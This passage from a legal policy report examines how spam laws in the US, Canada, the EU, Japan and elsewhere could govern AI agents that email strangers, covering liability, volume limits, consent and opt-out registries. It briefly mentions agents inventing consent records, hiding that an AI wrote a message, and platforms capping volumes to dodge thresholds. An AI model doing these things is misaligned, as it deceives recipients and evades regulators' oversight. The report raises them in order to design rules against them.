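CAN-SPAM divides responsibility between people who "initiate" a message and the "sender". The United States Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022) defines initiating as originating or transmitting a message, or procuring someone else to do so. Procuring means intentionally paying or inducing someone else to initiate a message "on one's behalf". Several people can initiate the same message. The sender is an initiator whose own product, service or website the message promotes. Initiators must include the notices the act requires. After a recipient opts out, the sender and anyone acting for the sender must stop writing to that person.

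These definitions are hard to apply when an agent decides on its own to email a stranger. An agent is presumably not a "person", so its operator hasn't procured the email from it. The definitions are more naturally read as saying that the operator originated the email using a tool, like someone who sets up an automatic mailing and never looks at the individual messages. The operator will usually be the sender too, because the research or fact-checking on offer is in effect the operator's business. An operator could reply that the whole instruction was "earn some money" and that the agent chose to send email. CAN-SPAM's phrase "originate or transmit" doesn't expressly require an order for each email, but it's uncertain how a court would treat that defence.

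Whether the platform is exempt depends on who chose the recipients. A company that only carries mail is exempt because it performs "routine conveyance", the automatic transmission of a message for which "another person" identified the recipients. In its 2008 statement the FTC quoted the Senate's explanation that an exempt company plays a technical role and "is not involved in coordinating the recipient addresses". If an operator uploads a list and the platform's servers send to it, the exemption seems to apply. If an agent running on the platform found the professor's address, no person identified the recipient, and the platform has no clear exemption for transmitting the email. Its best defence is probably that the agent's choices are legally the operator's.

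A platform is less likely to have procured the emails, though the FTC reads "induce" broadly. A seller that pays for website traffic or referrals is responsible for the emails that result, even if it never asked for any and even if a partner's partner sent them. Merely urging people to forward a message isn't enough. A platform that makes agents earn their tokens gives them a reason to solicit strangers, which resembles paying for referrals. But the FTC was writing about sellers whose own goods the emails advertised, and an agent selling map corrections is not obviously acting on the platform's behalf. An internet provider that sues must also show that the defendant knew of a pattern of violations or was "consciously avoiding knowing", which a platform would find hard to deny after receiving hundreds of complaints.

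In *Facebook v. Vachani* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered automated promotional emails triggered by Power Ventures, a rival social network. The emails named Facebook as the sender and ended "Thanks, The Facebook Team". Mintz (2016), a law firm, explains that the court counted Power, its users and Facebook itself as initiators, although Facebook was the company suing, so a platform can be an initiator of emails it never wanted. The ruling helped Power, because a "from" line that correctly names any one initiator isn't misleading. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's email from a platform's address satisfies the rule on headers without naming the operator, so an AI disclosure rule meant to identify both has to require both names explicitly.

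Canada's wording covers platforms more easily. Its law forbids anyone "to send or cause or permit to be sent" a commercial message that breaks the rules. A platform that gives agents mailboxes and lets them write to strangers plausibly permits the emails, even if nobody ordered a particular one. The law exempts telecommunications providers, and it defines a telecommunications service broadly enough that a platform might claim to offer one. But the exemption protects a company only when it is accused "merely" of enabling transmission, and a platform that also runs the software choosing the recipients does more.

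Other countries' verbs fall between these two. According to the Centre for Internet & Society's comparison of five countries, the British rules forbid people to transmit or "instigate" unsolicited marketing email, and instigating suggests more encouragement than permitting. Singapore treats a business as having authorised messages that it knowingly let someone else send to advertise its product, unless it took reasonable steps to stop them. That standard would also be fair for agent platforms if the law applied it to the messages they carry and not only to advertisements for their own products.

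Model developers are the least likely to be responsible under any of these laws. A developer that supplies text through a paid connection normally doesn't choose the recipients, control a mailbox or promote anything of its own in the email. Its fees rise with use, but charging by use is far from intentionally procuring a message. The word "permit" in Canada's law might conceivably cover a developer that knew a customer was sending unlawful email and kept serving that customer, though this stretches the word. A developer that also hosts agents is a platform for those agents and should have the same duties as other platforms.

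### Which messages to add together

Whether a volume threshold works also depends on who counts as the sender. A platform with 4,000 agents that each send 25 emails a day would exceed the limits that Singapore and the American criminal provision share if the platform is the sender, but not if each agent is counted separately.

| Who is counted | In 24 hours | In 30 days | In a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
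| Limit | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | |
| Operator with one agent | 25 | 750 | 9,125 | Below every limit |
| Operator with two agents | 50 | 1,500 | 18,250 | Over the monthly and yearly limits |
| Platform with 4,000 agents | 100,000 | 3 million | 36.5 million | Over every limit |

If each agent has a different operator, a rule that counts by operator covers none of the 100,000 daily emails. Even the yearly limit, which is the tightest, allows each agent 27 emails a day. A platform could cap its agents at that number in software and advertise them as exempt. With as many agents as iLands lists, the platform's agents could send more than 1.9 million emails a day at that rate.

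American legislators faced an earlier version of this problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Criminal Spam Act of 2003* (2003) describes "account churning", in which a spammer registered many email accounts under false names and sent from each in turn, so that no single account revealed the size of the mailing. The committee amended its bill to make clear that prosecutors could add up the emails from "any combination" of those accounts. The text of the offence in the Department of Justice's *Other Network Crime Statutes* keeps those words. This is a useful precedent for ignoring the boundaries between accounts, but it covers accounts that one offender obtained by lying, whereas the agents in the example have real, separate operators and involve no deception.

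The rule should therefore count all the emails that a platform's agents send without a person choosing the recipient and reading the text. Once the platform's total passes the limit, every such email should carry the disclosure, even the first one an agent sends. Only the platform can see the total, and it controls the software that would add the disclosure.

Counting this way is somewhat unfair to an operator whose single agent sends three emails a week, since other users of the platform can trigger the operator's duty to disclose. But the burden is trivial when the disclosure is a one-line notice that the platform inserts automatically. The unfairness would matter more if the same count triggered fees or checks against a registry, and a legislature might reasonably set a separate operator threshold for those.

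Ordinary mail providers need an exemption, or every large one would pass the limit within seconds. CAN-SPAM's routine conveyance rule can provide one if "another person" includes a customer whose agent runs elsewhere. But that would also exempt a company that sells mailboxes to agents without hosting the agents, and an operator who runs agents at home and connects them to such mailboxes would escape the count too. The rule should therefore also add up each operator's emails across all platforms and mailboxes. An operator with 40 agents spread evenly over 20 services, each agent sending 25 emails a day, would then count as one sender of 1,000 emails a day, even though no service would handle more than 50 of them.

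Companies could also try to split themselves into several senders. CAN-SPAM treats a division of a company as a separate sender if the email presents it that way throughout. If an AI disclosure rule did the same, a platform could give each group of agents its own brand. The rule should leave that provision out and count companies under common control as one sender.

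## Requiring consent before the first message

Opt-in is the strictest of the three spam rules, but every opt-in law has exceptions. AI agents can qualify for some of these exceptions with less effort than people can.

### Express consent, implied consent and existing customers

*Article 13 Unsolicited communications* of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires opt-in consent for marketing by email and by "automated calling and communication systems without human intervention". The example given is automatic calling machines, but the phrase also describes an AI agent fairly well, so it might cover agents that advertise through other channels.

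The main exception is the soft opt-in for existing customers. The business must have obtained the address in the context of a sale, and it must offer a free and easy way to object both when it collects the address and in every message.

"Sale" has a broad meaning here. In November 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about Inteligo Media, a publisher that sent a newsletter to people who had opened free accounts. Taylor Wessing's *European Court of Justice backs the Advocate General* (2025) explains that a sale can involve indirect remuneration instead of direct payment by the user. An agent platform could therefore probably advertise itself to anyone who opens a free account. The operators of its agents couldn't use the same addresses, because the exception covers only the business that collected them.

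Canada recognises both express and implied consent. Express consent requires a positive act, such as signing up on a website, and lasts until the person withdraws it. Implied consent often comes from an existing relationship, in which case it usually expires. It lasts two years after a purchase and six months after an inquiry, according to *From Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL) Guidance on Implied Consent*, published by the telecoms regulator, the CRTC.

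Canada's anti-spam act, as published by Justice Canada, treats a recipient's business relationship with anyone who sends, causes or permits a message as implied consent. Read literally, this could let all of a platform's agents lawfully send offers to anyone who buys a subscription from the platform. To prevent this, a rule for AI senders should count only a relationship with the agent's operator.

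Japan's opt-in law, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *特定電子メール法の改正等について* (2008) outlines, has similar exceptions.

| | EU, Article 13 | Canada | Japan since 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | A seller may advertise its own similar products | Implied consent for a limited time | A business may write to people it deals with |
| Published addresses | No exception for individuals; each state decides how to protect companies | Implied consent if the message is relevant to the recipient's role and no notice refuses such mail | Businesses and organisations may receive advertising unless a notice refuses it |
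| Emailed request for consent | National practice differs | Itself requires consent | Allowed if the person gave the sender the address |

In Canada, a company with no existing link to someone can't email to ask for consent, so it has to phone, write a letter or meet the person. Kablan reports that some Canadian parliamentarians called this rule a "catch 22". Kablan also cites Belgian regulators, who decided that a request for consent isn't advertising and can go by email. If AI agents could use the Belgian approach, the senders of the 40 pitches Sebo received might have emailed requests for permission to pitch instead.

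In Canada, the sender must prove consent. The Government of Canada's *Enforcement Advisory* (2016) places this burden on anyone "sending, causing or permitting the sending" of a commercial message, so a platform may have to keep evidence too. The EU's data protection regulation likewise requires anyone who relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. For an address found online, the CRTC suggests keeping a screenshot, or a record of the date, the email address and the web page. Someone who buys a list of addresses must still be able to prove consent for each one.

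An AI agent could keep consent records with almost no effort, but it could also invent them. In 2011, critics told a Japanese working group that senders could easily fake these records. Confirmation from the recipient's account is harder to fake. Under double opt-in, a business sends a confirmation email without advertising, and consent counts only after the recipient responds to it.

### Published business addresses

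The Canadian exception for published addresses matters most for AI outreach. The CRTC gives the example of a company that lists its staff's addresses on its website without stating that it refuses commercial mail. A training firm may write to the marketing officer about a course on social media marketing. It may not write to the chief operating officer about a course for administrative assistants, because the course is irrelevant to that officer's job.

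The pitch to the dental practice would probably pass this test. The practice publishes its address, and booking software is relevant to its business. Many of the iLands emails might pass too, since an offer to check facts is relevant to a journalist's work. Canada's opt-in law may therefore allow much of the outreach that people complained about in 2026, if each message identifies the sender and includes a way to unsubscribe.

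Canadian decisions have narrowed the exception somewhat. Bennett Jones' *CRTC Assesses Conspicuous Publication Basis of Implied Consent in CASL Enforcement Decision* describes a decision in which the CRTC held that the law requires more than "the simple public availability of electronic addresses". The address must appear in a way that makes it reasonable to infer consent to that type of message. An appeal court refused to find that CompuFinder, a seller of training courses, had implied consent for many addresses that came from third-party websites. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Confirms Constitutionality of Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation* adds that CompuFinder failed to qualify for a separate exemption for messages between businesses because it couldn't show that the recipients had bought similar courses or planned to.

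These limits work well against a sender who copies addresses from a directory and sends everyone the same advertisement, but less well against an AI agent that reads the practice's website, checks for a notice refusing such mail and writes a relevant message.

Japan's ministry defended its exception for published email addresses by arguing that people publish them mainly to receive email. A dental practice wants to hear from strangers, but mostly from patients. A rule for AI senders could keep the exception for messages that a person addressed and read before sending, and require actual consent for the rest.

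In the EU, whether a sender needs consent can depend on how the recipient's business is organised. A dentist who practises alone is a natural person and has the full protection of Article 13, while an incorporated practice has only the protection that its member state gives companies.

### Japan's change from opt-out to opt-in

Japan's parliament voted unanimously to replace the opt-out rule of 2002 with opt-in, which took effect on 1 December 2008. A draft report by the ministry's study group, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *迷惑メールへの対応の在り方に関する研究会 最終とりまとめ（案）* (2008), gives three main reasons:

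- People who opted out had to give their address to the sender, and bad senders used it to send them more spam.
- Most legitimate businesses already asked for consent.
- Most major countries had adopted opt-in, and Japan wanted compatible rules as spam from abroad increased.

In July 2011, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications evaluated the opt-in rule in *迷惑メールへの対応の在り方に関する提言* (2011). It found that the government had issued an average of 7.36 orders a year against senders under opt-in, compared with 0.94 under opt-out. The ministry concluded that opt-in had helped enforcement and needed no revision, and it found no case where requiring consent had excessively burdened senders. However, the ministry was judging its own law, and the higher rate still amounted to fewer than 20 orders in about two and a half years.

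The switch to opt-in plausibly contributed to the increase by making violations easier to prove. Under opt-out, a regulator must show that someone refused and that the sender wrote again. Only one of the six orders issued before the change involved that offence, and all six cited missing labels or sender details. Under opt-in, the regulator can ask the sender for proof of consent. But the 2008 amendments also let the government act against businesses that hired someone else to send the mail, and let it ask providers to identify their customers. Those powers may explain part of the increase.

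The evidence that opt-in reduced spam is much weaker. Spam made up between 65% and 73% of email from January 2009 to May 2011, with no lasting fall, according to the ministry's monthly figures from 14 telecoms companies. The share was about 75% in an earlier count at four large providers in March 2008, but the two counts covered different companies, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

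Most spam was also coming from outside Japan before opt-in began. The draft report gives the foreign share of spam that reached monitoring devices in the first half of each year:

| Year | Sent to computers | Sent to mobile phones |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 72.0% | 1.7% |
| 2007 | 94.5% | 48.4% |
| 2008 | 96.9% | 93.7% |

Opt-in therefore didn't cause the move abroad, although stricter rules could still have discouraged spammers from returning. In 2011 the foreign share was still above 90% for both kinds of device. These figures show where the sending machines were, but the advertisers may have been elsewhere. About 70% of the spam arriving in Japan advertised dating sites. The Japanese internet provider IIJ reported in its *メールテクニカルレポート* (2009) that observers suspected many Japanese spammers had bases in China and South Korea. The new power over clients allowed Japan to act when the business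 behind such mail was in Japan, though pursuing the sender abroad remained difficult.

A second event makes the change harder to evaluate. On 11 November 2008, less than three weeks before Japan's new rule took effect, two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company. Its network carried the control servers for several botnets, which are groups of infected computers that criminals operate remotely. Spam made up 86.1% of the email IIJ received in the first week of September, but 68.0% in the week of 17 November, when the amount of spam had fallen to nearly a third of its September level.

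Weekly figures show that IIJ's spam share fell before the new law took effect and had largely recovered, to 81.7%, by the end of December, the law's first month. Comparing only September with December would show a fall of more than four percentage points, which a reader might credit to the law.

Japan's experience therefore supports opt-in mainly because it makes enforcement easier. That may help more against AI outreach than it did against botnets, because a platform like iLands has a public website and a known founder. It helps little against someone who runs an agent anonymously.

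### South Korea and Canada

South Korea introduced opt-in in stages. It began requiring consent for advertising to phones in March 2005, but kept opt-out for email to computers until 2014. A difference in spam between the two channels during those nine years could have come from something other than opt-in, because sending a text usually costs more than sending an email, and phone companies have more control over their networks.

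Korean enforcement figures are also a reason for caution about Japan's. The Japanese evaluation reports that Korea imposed about 5,000 fines, worth some 78 billion won, between 2001 and 2009. Email to computers was still under opt-out throughout, so a regulator can evidently punish many senders without a general opt-in rule. Korea's consent rule for advertising is still in use, and the Korea Internet and Security Agency revised its guidance on the rule in March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Internet and Security Agency published revised guidance on user consent requirements* (2026)).

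Canada's law took effect on 1 July 2014. Kablan cites estimates from Symantec, a security company, that spam made up 66% of the world's email in 2013 and 54.6% in 2017. Symantec sold protection against spam, so it had an interest in presenting spam as a serious problem, which makes the decline it reported somewhat more believable. The larger problem is that the figures are worldwide, and Canada accounts for too little of the world's email to have caused the fall. Better filters or the loss of botnets could have contributed. Showing that the law reduced spam would require evidence that spam fell faster in Canada than in similar countries.

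For the first 36 months, Canada treated many existing relationships as implied consent even if they were older than the normal limits, so comparing 2013 with 2015 would test only a partial version of the rule. Spam's share of email is also a poor measure of opt-in's effect. Law-abiding companies may respond by sending fewer newsletters, which would reduce ordinary email and could make the spam share rise.

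Kablan doubts that Canada's rule differs much in practice from the American opt-out. One reason is an exception for referrals, which lets a business send one message without consent to someone an existing customer recommended. A business could reward customers for passing on their friends' addresses, then ask those friends for more addresses. An AI agent could run this chain continuously and write a different message to each person, so a rule for AI senders should leave out this exception.

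In 2017, a Canadian parliamentary committee found that businesses often failed to realise the country's anti-spam law applied to them because they didn't think of their own messages as spam. The committee recommended that official guidance stop calling it an anti-spam law. Someone operating a single AI agent could easily assume that a law on "mass AI messaging" didn't apply to them.

### AI voices on American telephones

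American telephone law already requires opt-in consent for some AI calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires callers to get prior express consent before using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to homes (FCC, 2024). Most such calls to mobile phones also need consent. In February 2024 the FCC, the federal communications regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so callers can't avoid the consent rule by replacing a recording with a conversational AI system.

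Oddly, this means an AI agent can email a dentist without asking, but generally needs consent before calling the dentist's mobile phone with a synthetic voice. The difference has some justification, since a ringing phone interrupts people more than an email does. But the law made this distinction long before one agent could easily do both.

Later in 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new disclosure duties. According to *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts*, these would add to the existing consent rules without replacing them. Callers would have to disclose the use of AI when they seek consent and, according to a summary on JD Supra, again at the start of each call. Senders of automated texts would have to disclose it only when they seek consent.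 The proposal would also exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an AI voice to make their own calls. The FCC does not appear to have adopted these rules.

In 2026 the regulator considered loosening the rule. Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked it to let political callers use recorded or AI voices on mobile phones without prior consent. The group offered to limit the number of calls and let people opt out, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). This would in effect move political calls from opt-in to opt-out. The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

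Swenson (2026) reports the arguments on both sides in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*. Club for Growth argued that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the current rule restricts speech. Critics pointed to the 2024 robocall that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in a primary. Rouzer (2026) warned of more unwanted calls and more deepfakes in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, published by the National Consumer Law Center.

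Some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply if the FCC granted the request. But a consent rule is easier to enforce against a deceptive call, because the regulator only has to show that the voice was artificial and that the voter hadn't consented, not that the message was false or that the caller meant to mislead anyone.

### Three ways to add consent to an AI rule

A legislature could apply consent to AI outreach in at least three ways.

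| Design | AI email to a stranger | AI email to someone who agreed to marketing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsolicited AI outreach | Forbidden | Allowed | Gives senders a reason to hide the AI |
| Consent that names AI contact | Forbidden | Allowed only if the person also agreed to AI contact | Companies can put the consent in standard forms |
| Disclosure when the sender seeks consent | Unaffected | Allowed if the request for consent mentioned AI | Doesn't apply to senders who never ask |

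A ban on unsolicited email from AI agents would stop the most messages, but it would discourage the agents from identifying themselves. If people may still send such email, an agent that includes the line "Sent by an AI agent on iLands" is admitting that it broke the law. Agents that identify themselves would be easy to catch, and the rest would pretend to be people. A heavier penalty for concealment would help only if regulators could detect it. Opt-in laws that apply to both humans and AI avoid this problem, because hiding the AI doesn't make the message lawful.

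Asking people specifically for consent to AI contact gives them a choice that ordinary marketing consent doesn't. Someone might want a shop's weekly offers but not an AI agent that answers every reply with another sales argument. But every company might add "including by AI" to its sign-up form without anyone noticing. The FCC's proposal for texts has this weakness, because people would learn only that their consent "may include" AI-generated content.

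Japan's anti-spam law doesn't require consent to particular kinds of advertising, but the study group said that an ordinary person must be able to notice what they are agreeing to. Official guidance also recommends that consent boxes start unticked. An AI rule could build on this by requiring a separate unticked box for AI contact and forbidding companies to make that consent a condition of receiving ordinary messages.

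Disclosing the use of AI when asking for consent is the cheapest design, and it suits businesses that already have a sign-up form. It doesn't cover cold email, which is sent without an earlier request for consent. Someone who signs up in January may also forget by June that an AI system would be writing, so the message should carry a disclosure too.

A legislature that mainly wants honest identification should avoid the ban. It could keep one consent rule for all commercial email, whether a person or an AI writes it, and require specific consent for AI phone calls or long sales conversations. Countries without a general opt-in rule would have to decide separately whether to adopt one.

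### Costs for small firms, researchers and charities

Opt-in favours businesses that already have customers. An established software company can advertise to its existing customers under the soft opt-in, but a new start-up has none. Japan's finding that opt-in caused no excessive burden only partly answers this concern, because the evidence came largely from an industry where most legitimate advertisers already had consent. The exemption for messages that a person addresses and reads would help more, by letting a founder write to 20 dental practices by hand, though it would not cover 20,000 messages sent through an agent.

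If the rule covered messages of every kind, researchers could send survey invitations only to people who had already agreed to hear from them. Such surveys would miss most of the population and might give misleading results. But if thousands of AI agents send invitations, people may stop answering any of them. The rule could let each study send each person one invitation, with a clear AI disclosure and no reminders.

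Canadian universities also objected that they couldn't tell whether messages such as those recruiting students would count as commercial. Kablan reports that they asked for a full exemption, with limited success. Australia exempts educational institutions' messages to groups such as students, former students and their households. This exemption is easier to apply because it depends on who receives the message.

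Critics also argue that opt-in interferes with ordinary relationships. Kablan cites two Canadian scholars, Crowne and Provato, who point out that first cousins don't have a "family relationship" under the Canadian regulations, so one cousin who emails another about a business may need to meet the law's formal requirements. Crowne and Provato considered the law unconstitutional, but the appeal court upheld it in the CompuFinder case.

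Anti-spam laws have generally treated charities more leniently. Justice Canada's *Electronic Commerce Protection Regulations* (2013) exempt messages whose main purpose is to raise money for a registered charity or to seek political contributions. Japan's law doesn't cover non-profit or political email. An iLands agent that asks for donations wouldn't qualify for the Canadian charity exemption, because it isn't a registered charity.

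But an AI rule shouldn't copy the Canadian exemption unchanged, because it frees these senders from the law's requirements to identify themselves and offer a way to unsubscribe, as well as from asking for consent. A charity that uses an AI agent to write to a million people may have a good reason not to ask each of them first, but that reason doesn't justify hiding that an AI wrote the message or ignoring people who ask the charity to stop.

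## Opt-outs and do-not-contact registries

Instead of requiring consent, a law can let recipients opt out. Under CAN-SPAM, they must do this separately for each sender. A do-not-contact registry lets them opt out of messages from all covered senders at once, but someone has to run the registry and senders have to check it.

### How CAN-SPAM's opt-out works

The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) describes the act's three opt-out duties in detail. Every commercial email must tell recipients that they can opt out and include a working return address or link for opting out. The sender must stop within ten business days of a request. The sender may offer a menu of message types if one option stops them all. After an opt-out, the sender may not sell or pass on the address, except to help somebody comply with the law.

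Under the U.S. Code, an opt-out request stops only messages "from that sender at the electronic mail address where the message was received", so a professor with a university address and a private one may have to refuse the same sender twice. Smith (2006) explains in *Spam*, a report for Congress, that the FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue a sender who ignores a request, but individuals can't.

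CAN-SPAM gives senders ten business days to honor an opt-out. In 2005 the FTC proposed cutting this to three, but it kept ten in its final rule. An agent platform can update a shared do-not-contact list in seconds, so a rule for AI senders could require them to stop within a day. The rule should also treat any clear refusal in a reply as an opt-out, whereas CAN-SPAM lets the sender specify how recipients opt out.

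### The 2005 retailer test

The FTC tested whether 100 leading online retailers obeyed the opt-out rules. Its staff created three email accounts, signed each one up for the retailers' promotions, monitored them for six weeks and then asked the retailers to stop. Every retailer that had sent email provided a notice and a way to opt out. 89% honoured all three requests, and another 4% honoured some.

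Large retailers are the senders most likely to comply. MediaPost's *Just An Online Minute... FTC* called the results "hardly surprising", because these companies have too much at stake. The FTC staff had also signed up for the emails, so the test didn't cover messages to strangers.

Results for email in general were far worse. MX Logic, an email security company, checked 10,000 random messages a week against several CAN-SPAM requirements, including an opt-out mechanism. On average, 3% met all of them. The company sold spam protection, and a message could fail for reasons unrelated to opt-outs, but those problems don't easily explain so large a gap.

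An FTC official offered a more encouraging comparison, saying that 66% of opt-out links in commercial email didn't work before the act (Magill, 2005, *FTC*). But that figure covers commercial email in general, so comparing it with the 89% for leading retailers doesn't show how much the law helped.

Few people used opt-outs on unknown senders anyway. In an October 2003 survey by Bigfoot Interactive, an email marketing company, 83% said they would delete or ignore unsolicited email from an unknown sender, and only 4% would unsubscribe or reply. Many people believed that opting out confirmed to a spammer that their address worked, and an opt-out does little good if people are afraid to use it. In 2002, the FTC and its partners tested the links in more than 200 spam messages and found that most were broken but that using them didn't bring more spam. Japan's study group later reached the opposite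 conclusion about bad senders in Japan.

### One recipient and a thousand senders

Suppose 1,000 agents find the same professor, and the law treats each agent as a separate sender. The professor refuses each one after its first message, and every refusal takes effect immediately. The professor still receives:

1,000 senders × 1 message each = 1,000 messages

Reading and refusing them at twenty seconds per message takes more than five and a half hours. If each agent writes every business day and uses the full ten days to process the refusal, the total can lawfully reach 11,000 messages.

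Refusing existing agents also doesn't stop new ones from writing. If 20 new agents find the professor every day, the professor still receives 20 first messages a day.

The result depends heavily on how many agents one refusal covers. In the table below, 500 operators run the 1,000 agents on ten platforms, and each refusal takes effect before the next agent writes.

| One refusal covers | Messages the professor receives | Main weakness |
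|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1,000 | The operator can start another agent |
| One operator's agents | 500 | The operator can open an account under another name |
| One platform's agents | 10 | The operator can move to another platform |
| All AI senders | 1, or none if the professor registers beforehand | It also blocks AI messages the professor would welcome |

A recipient can refuse messages from all of an operator's agents without knowing who the operator is, because the platform can apply the refusal to every agent on the same account. That would help with emails like the one Schneier reprints, in which the agent had to keep its operator's identity secret.

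A platform-wide refusal should be the default because it saves recipients the most work without needing a central list. Recipients who like one agent could still refuse only the others, as iLands' link already offers a choice between one email and everything. The rule should also bind the operator, so that moving an agent to a new platform doesn't cancel the refusal. But to enforce this, platforms would have to share refused addresses, and each copy of the list would make a leak more likely.

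### What Do Not Call did and didn't stop

The US National Do Not Call Registry opened in 2003. People register their phone numbers, and telemarketers must remove those numbers from their lists. According to the FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), people had registered more than 61.5 million numbers and reported about 400,000 violations by the end of May 2004. In a poll that February, 57% of American adults said they had signed up. Of those, 92% reported fewer telemarketing calls and 25% reported none. These are people's own impressions, but such a large majority is hard to explain without a real fall in calls.

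The FTC attributed this success mainly to the callers. Most telemarketers were law-abiding businesses that cared about their reputations. The rest had reason to fear getting caught, because phone companies record where each call came from so they can bill the caller. In a telemarketing fraud case, the FTC could often gather enough evidence with at most one formal demand for information. By contrast, a prosecutor in Washington State needed 14 such demands and four months just to identify one spammer.

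The do-not-call registry never covered calls from political campaigns, charities or pollsters, or calls from companies to their recent customers. It also depended on being able to trace callers. In 2004 only the most sophisticated telemarketers could fake their caller ID without help from a phone company. Cheap internet calling later made this easy, and illegal robocalls reached registered numbers in huge quantities. The registry still deters companies that obey the law, but a caller who can't be traced has little reason to check it.

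### The 2004 report on a Do Not Email registry

Smith describes an earlier, voluntary registry for email, the E-mail Preference Service, which a trade group called the Direct Marketing Association started in January 2000. Its members had to remove registered people from their lists before sending unsolicited advertising. Critics objected that most spam came from companies outside the association. In October 2002 the association agreed and began to support legislation.

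In CAN-SPAM, Congress told the FTC to produce a plan for a national registry and explain any concerns about it. The agency interviewed more than 80 people, asked companies for designs and hired three computer scientists: Edward Felten of Princeton, Aviel Rubin of Johns Hopkins and Matthew Bishop of the University of California, Davis. It considered three models.

| Model | How it would work | Main objection |
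|---|---|---|
| Individual addresses | Marketers remove registered addresses from their lists | Spammers could use the registry to find working addresses |
| Domains | The owner of a domain registers it, and marketers remove every address there | Spammers would ignore it |
| Forwarding service | Marketers give their messages to an approved service, which delivers them only to unregistered addresses | Spammers would evade it, and it could disrupt email |

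Under the first model, marketers must learn which addresses to avoid, so a spammer can use the registry to find real ones. If a spammer submits a million guessed addresses and gets 990,000 back, the missing 10,000 belong to real people who have confirmed their registration by email. Sellers charged up to 50 cents for a verified address at the time. The FTC expected 300 million registrations, which would be worth $3 million even at one cent each. This is less of a problem for phone numbers, because callers can easily find working ones by dialling in sequence.

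Companies suggested encrypting the list with one-way hashes. A hash function turns an address into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back into the address. A marketer would hash its own list, submit the hashes and see which ones came back. But because the marketer knows which address produced each hash, it can still tell which addresses are registered. Felten concluded that this was about as secure as letting marketers look up addresses in the database. Rubin noted that an ordinary desktop computer could hash millions of addresses in seconds.

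Another suggestion was to plant secret addresses in the registry and watch them for spam. This could reveal that somebody had stolen an unencrypted copy, but only after the theft. It wouldn't catch a spammer who submitted guessed addresses, because nobody would guess a long random one.

The experts differed somewhat on the forwarding service. Bishop thought it might need tens of thousands of servers to avoid congestion, and Rubin warned that one attack on it could disable email for the whole country. Felten believed it could work without disrupting email, but he still advised against it because the spammers causing the problem would ignore the registry.

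The domain model avoided the leak, since domain names are already public. The FTC objected that internet providers already banned unsolicited bulk email and spammers sent it anyway. It also compared the model to the United Kingdom's opt-in rule, under which spam rose from 54.9% of email in December 2003 to 60.1% in April 2004. That comparison is weak because spam's share had been rising since at least June 2003, and four months is too short to judge the rule.

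The evidence on enforcement was stronger. One large provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in 2003 and linked only 2.6 million of them to anyone. It found enough information to sue or warn 91 senders, spending an average of 133 hours on each. Meng Weng Wong, who founded the group behind SPF, told eWeek that without accountability a do-not-email list would be like a "do not break into my house list". Some people argued that a registry would make violations easy to prove, but prosecutors replied that the hard part was finding the spammer.

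The FTC (2004) concluded that any registry without effective authentication was "doomed to fail", in a report the commissioners voted 5–0 to issue. The agency proposed to promote authentication first, and to consider making it compulsory if the market didn't settle on a standard. It would then reconsider a registry if spam was still a serious problem, a registry could substantially reduce it, and new technology had removed the security and privacy risks.

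### Registries in Michigan, Utah and Singapore

Michigan and Utah opened registries for children's email addresses and phone numbers in 2005, against the FTC's advice. Companies that advertise products such as alcohol, tobacco or gambling must check their contact lists against these registries every month. The FTC warned that a list of children's addresses could help paedophiles as well as spammers, and that staff or hackers could misuse it.

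The states' safeguards limit the leak of registered addresses but don't prevent it. The Utah Child Protection Registry says that senders' lists never leave their own computers and that checking up to ten million entries usually takes less than an hour, but senders still learn which addresses to remove. Utah Code's *Child Protection Registry* makes misusing that information a felony. It also requires the state to warn registrants that their addresses "may be at a greater risk of being misappropriated" by marketers who break the law.

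The states also try to control who gets access. Michigan requires a sender's legal name, tax number, domains and mail servers' internet addresses, according to the Michigan Child Protection Registry's *Sender Compliance Information*. The registry's *Check the Status of a Registered Contact Point* page emails the answer to the address being checked, so a stranger can't use it to test addresses. Utah offers lower fees to senders who let the registry stop unusual checks. Under the Utah Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Emergency (120-Day) Rule* (2025), the sender must then confirm that it isn't trying to abuse the system. This could catch a company that suddenly submits ten million guessed addresses, but one that submits a few thousand each month might look normal.

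Michigan charges 0.7 cents per address for each check, so checking a million addresses every month would cost $84,000 a year. Multichannel Merchant reports that Utah originally charged $5 per 1,000 addresses, or $60,000 a year for the same list. These fees would be negligible for an agent that writes to only a few people a day.

These registries show that a state can run an address list for two decades, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Utah's attorney general once claimed more than 225,000 registrations, according to Legal Newsline, but that figure doesn't measure how many advertisements the registry stopped. Utah let the rule containing the registry's procedures expire in October 2024 and didn't replace it until May 2025.

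Singapore has a registry for phone numbers but not for email. Its Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2014, lets people refuse marketing calls, texts and faxes separately. A business must check the registry before sending marketing to a Singapore number unless the person has clearly consented. An AI agent selling through a messaging app that identifies people by phone number would have to check it too. The registry doesn't cover business-to-business marketing, so the dental practice couldn't use it to refuse a pitch for booking software. Phone numbers suit a registry better than email addresses do because a spammer gains little from confirming that an eight-digit number is in use.

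### Whether the 2004 objection still holds

Email authentication is now widespread, and large mail providers require it from bulk senders. This weakens the FTC's objection about enforcement but not its objection about leaks, because a company that checks a list still learns which addresses are on it, even if it authenticates its email.

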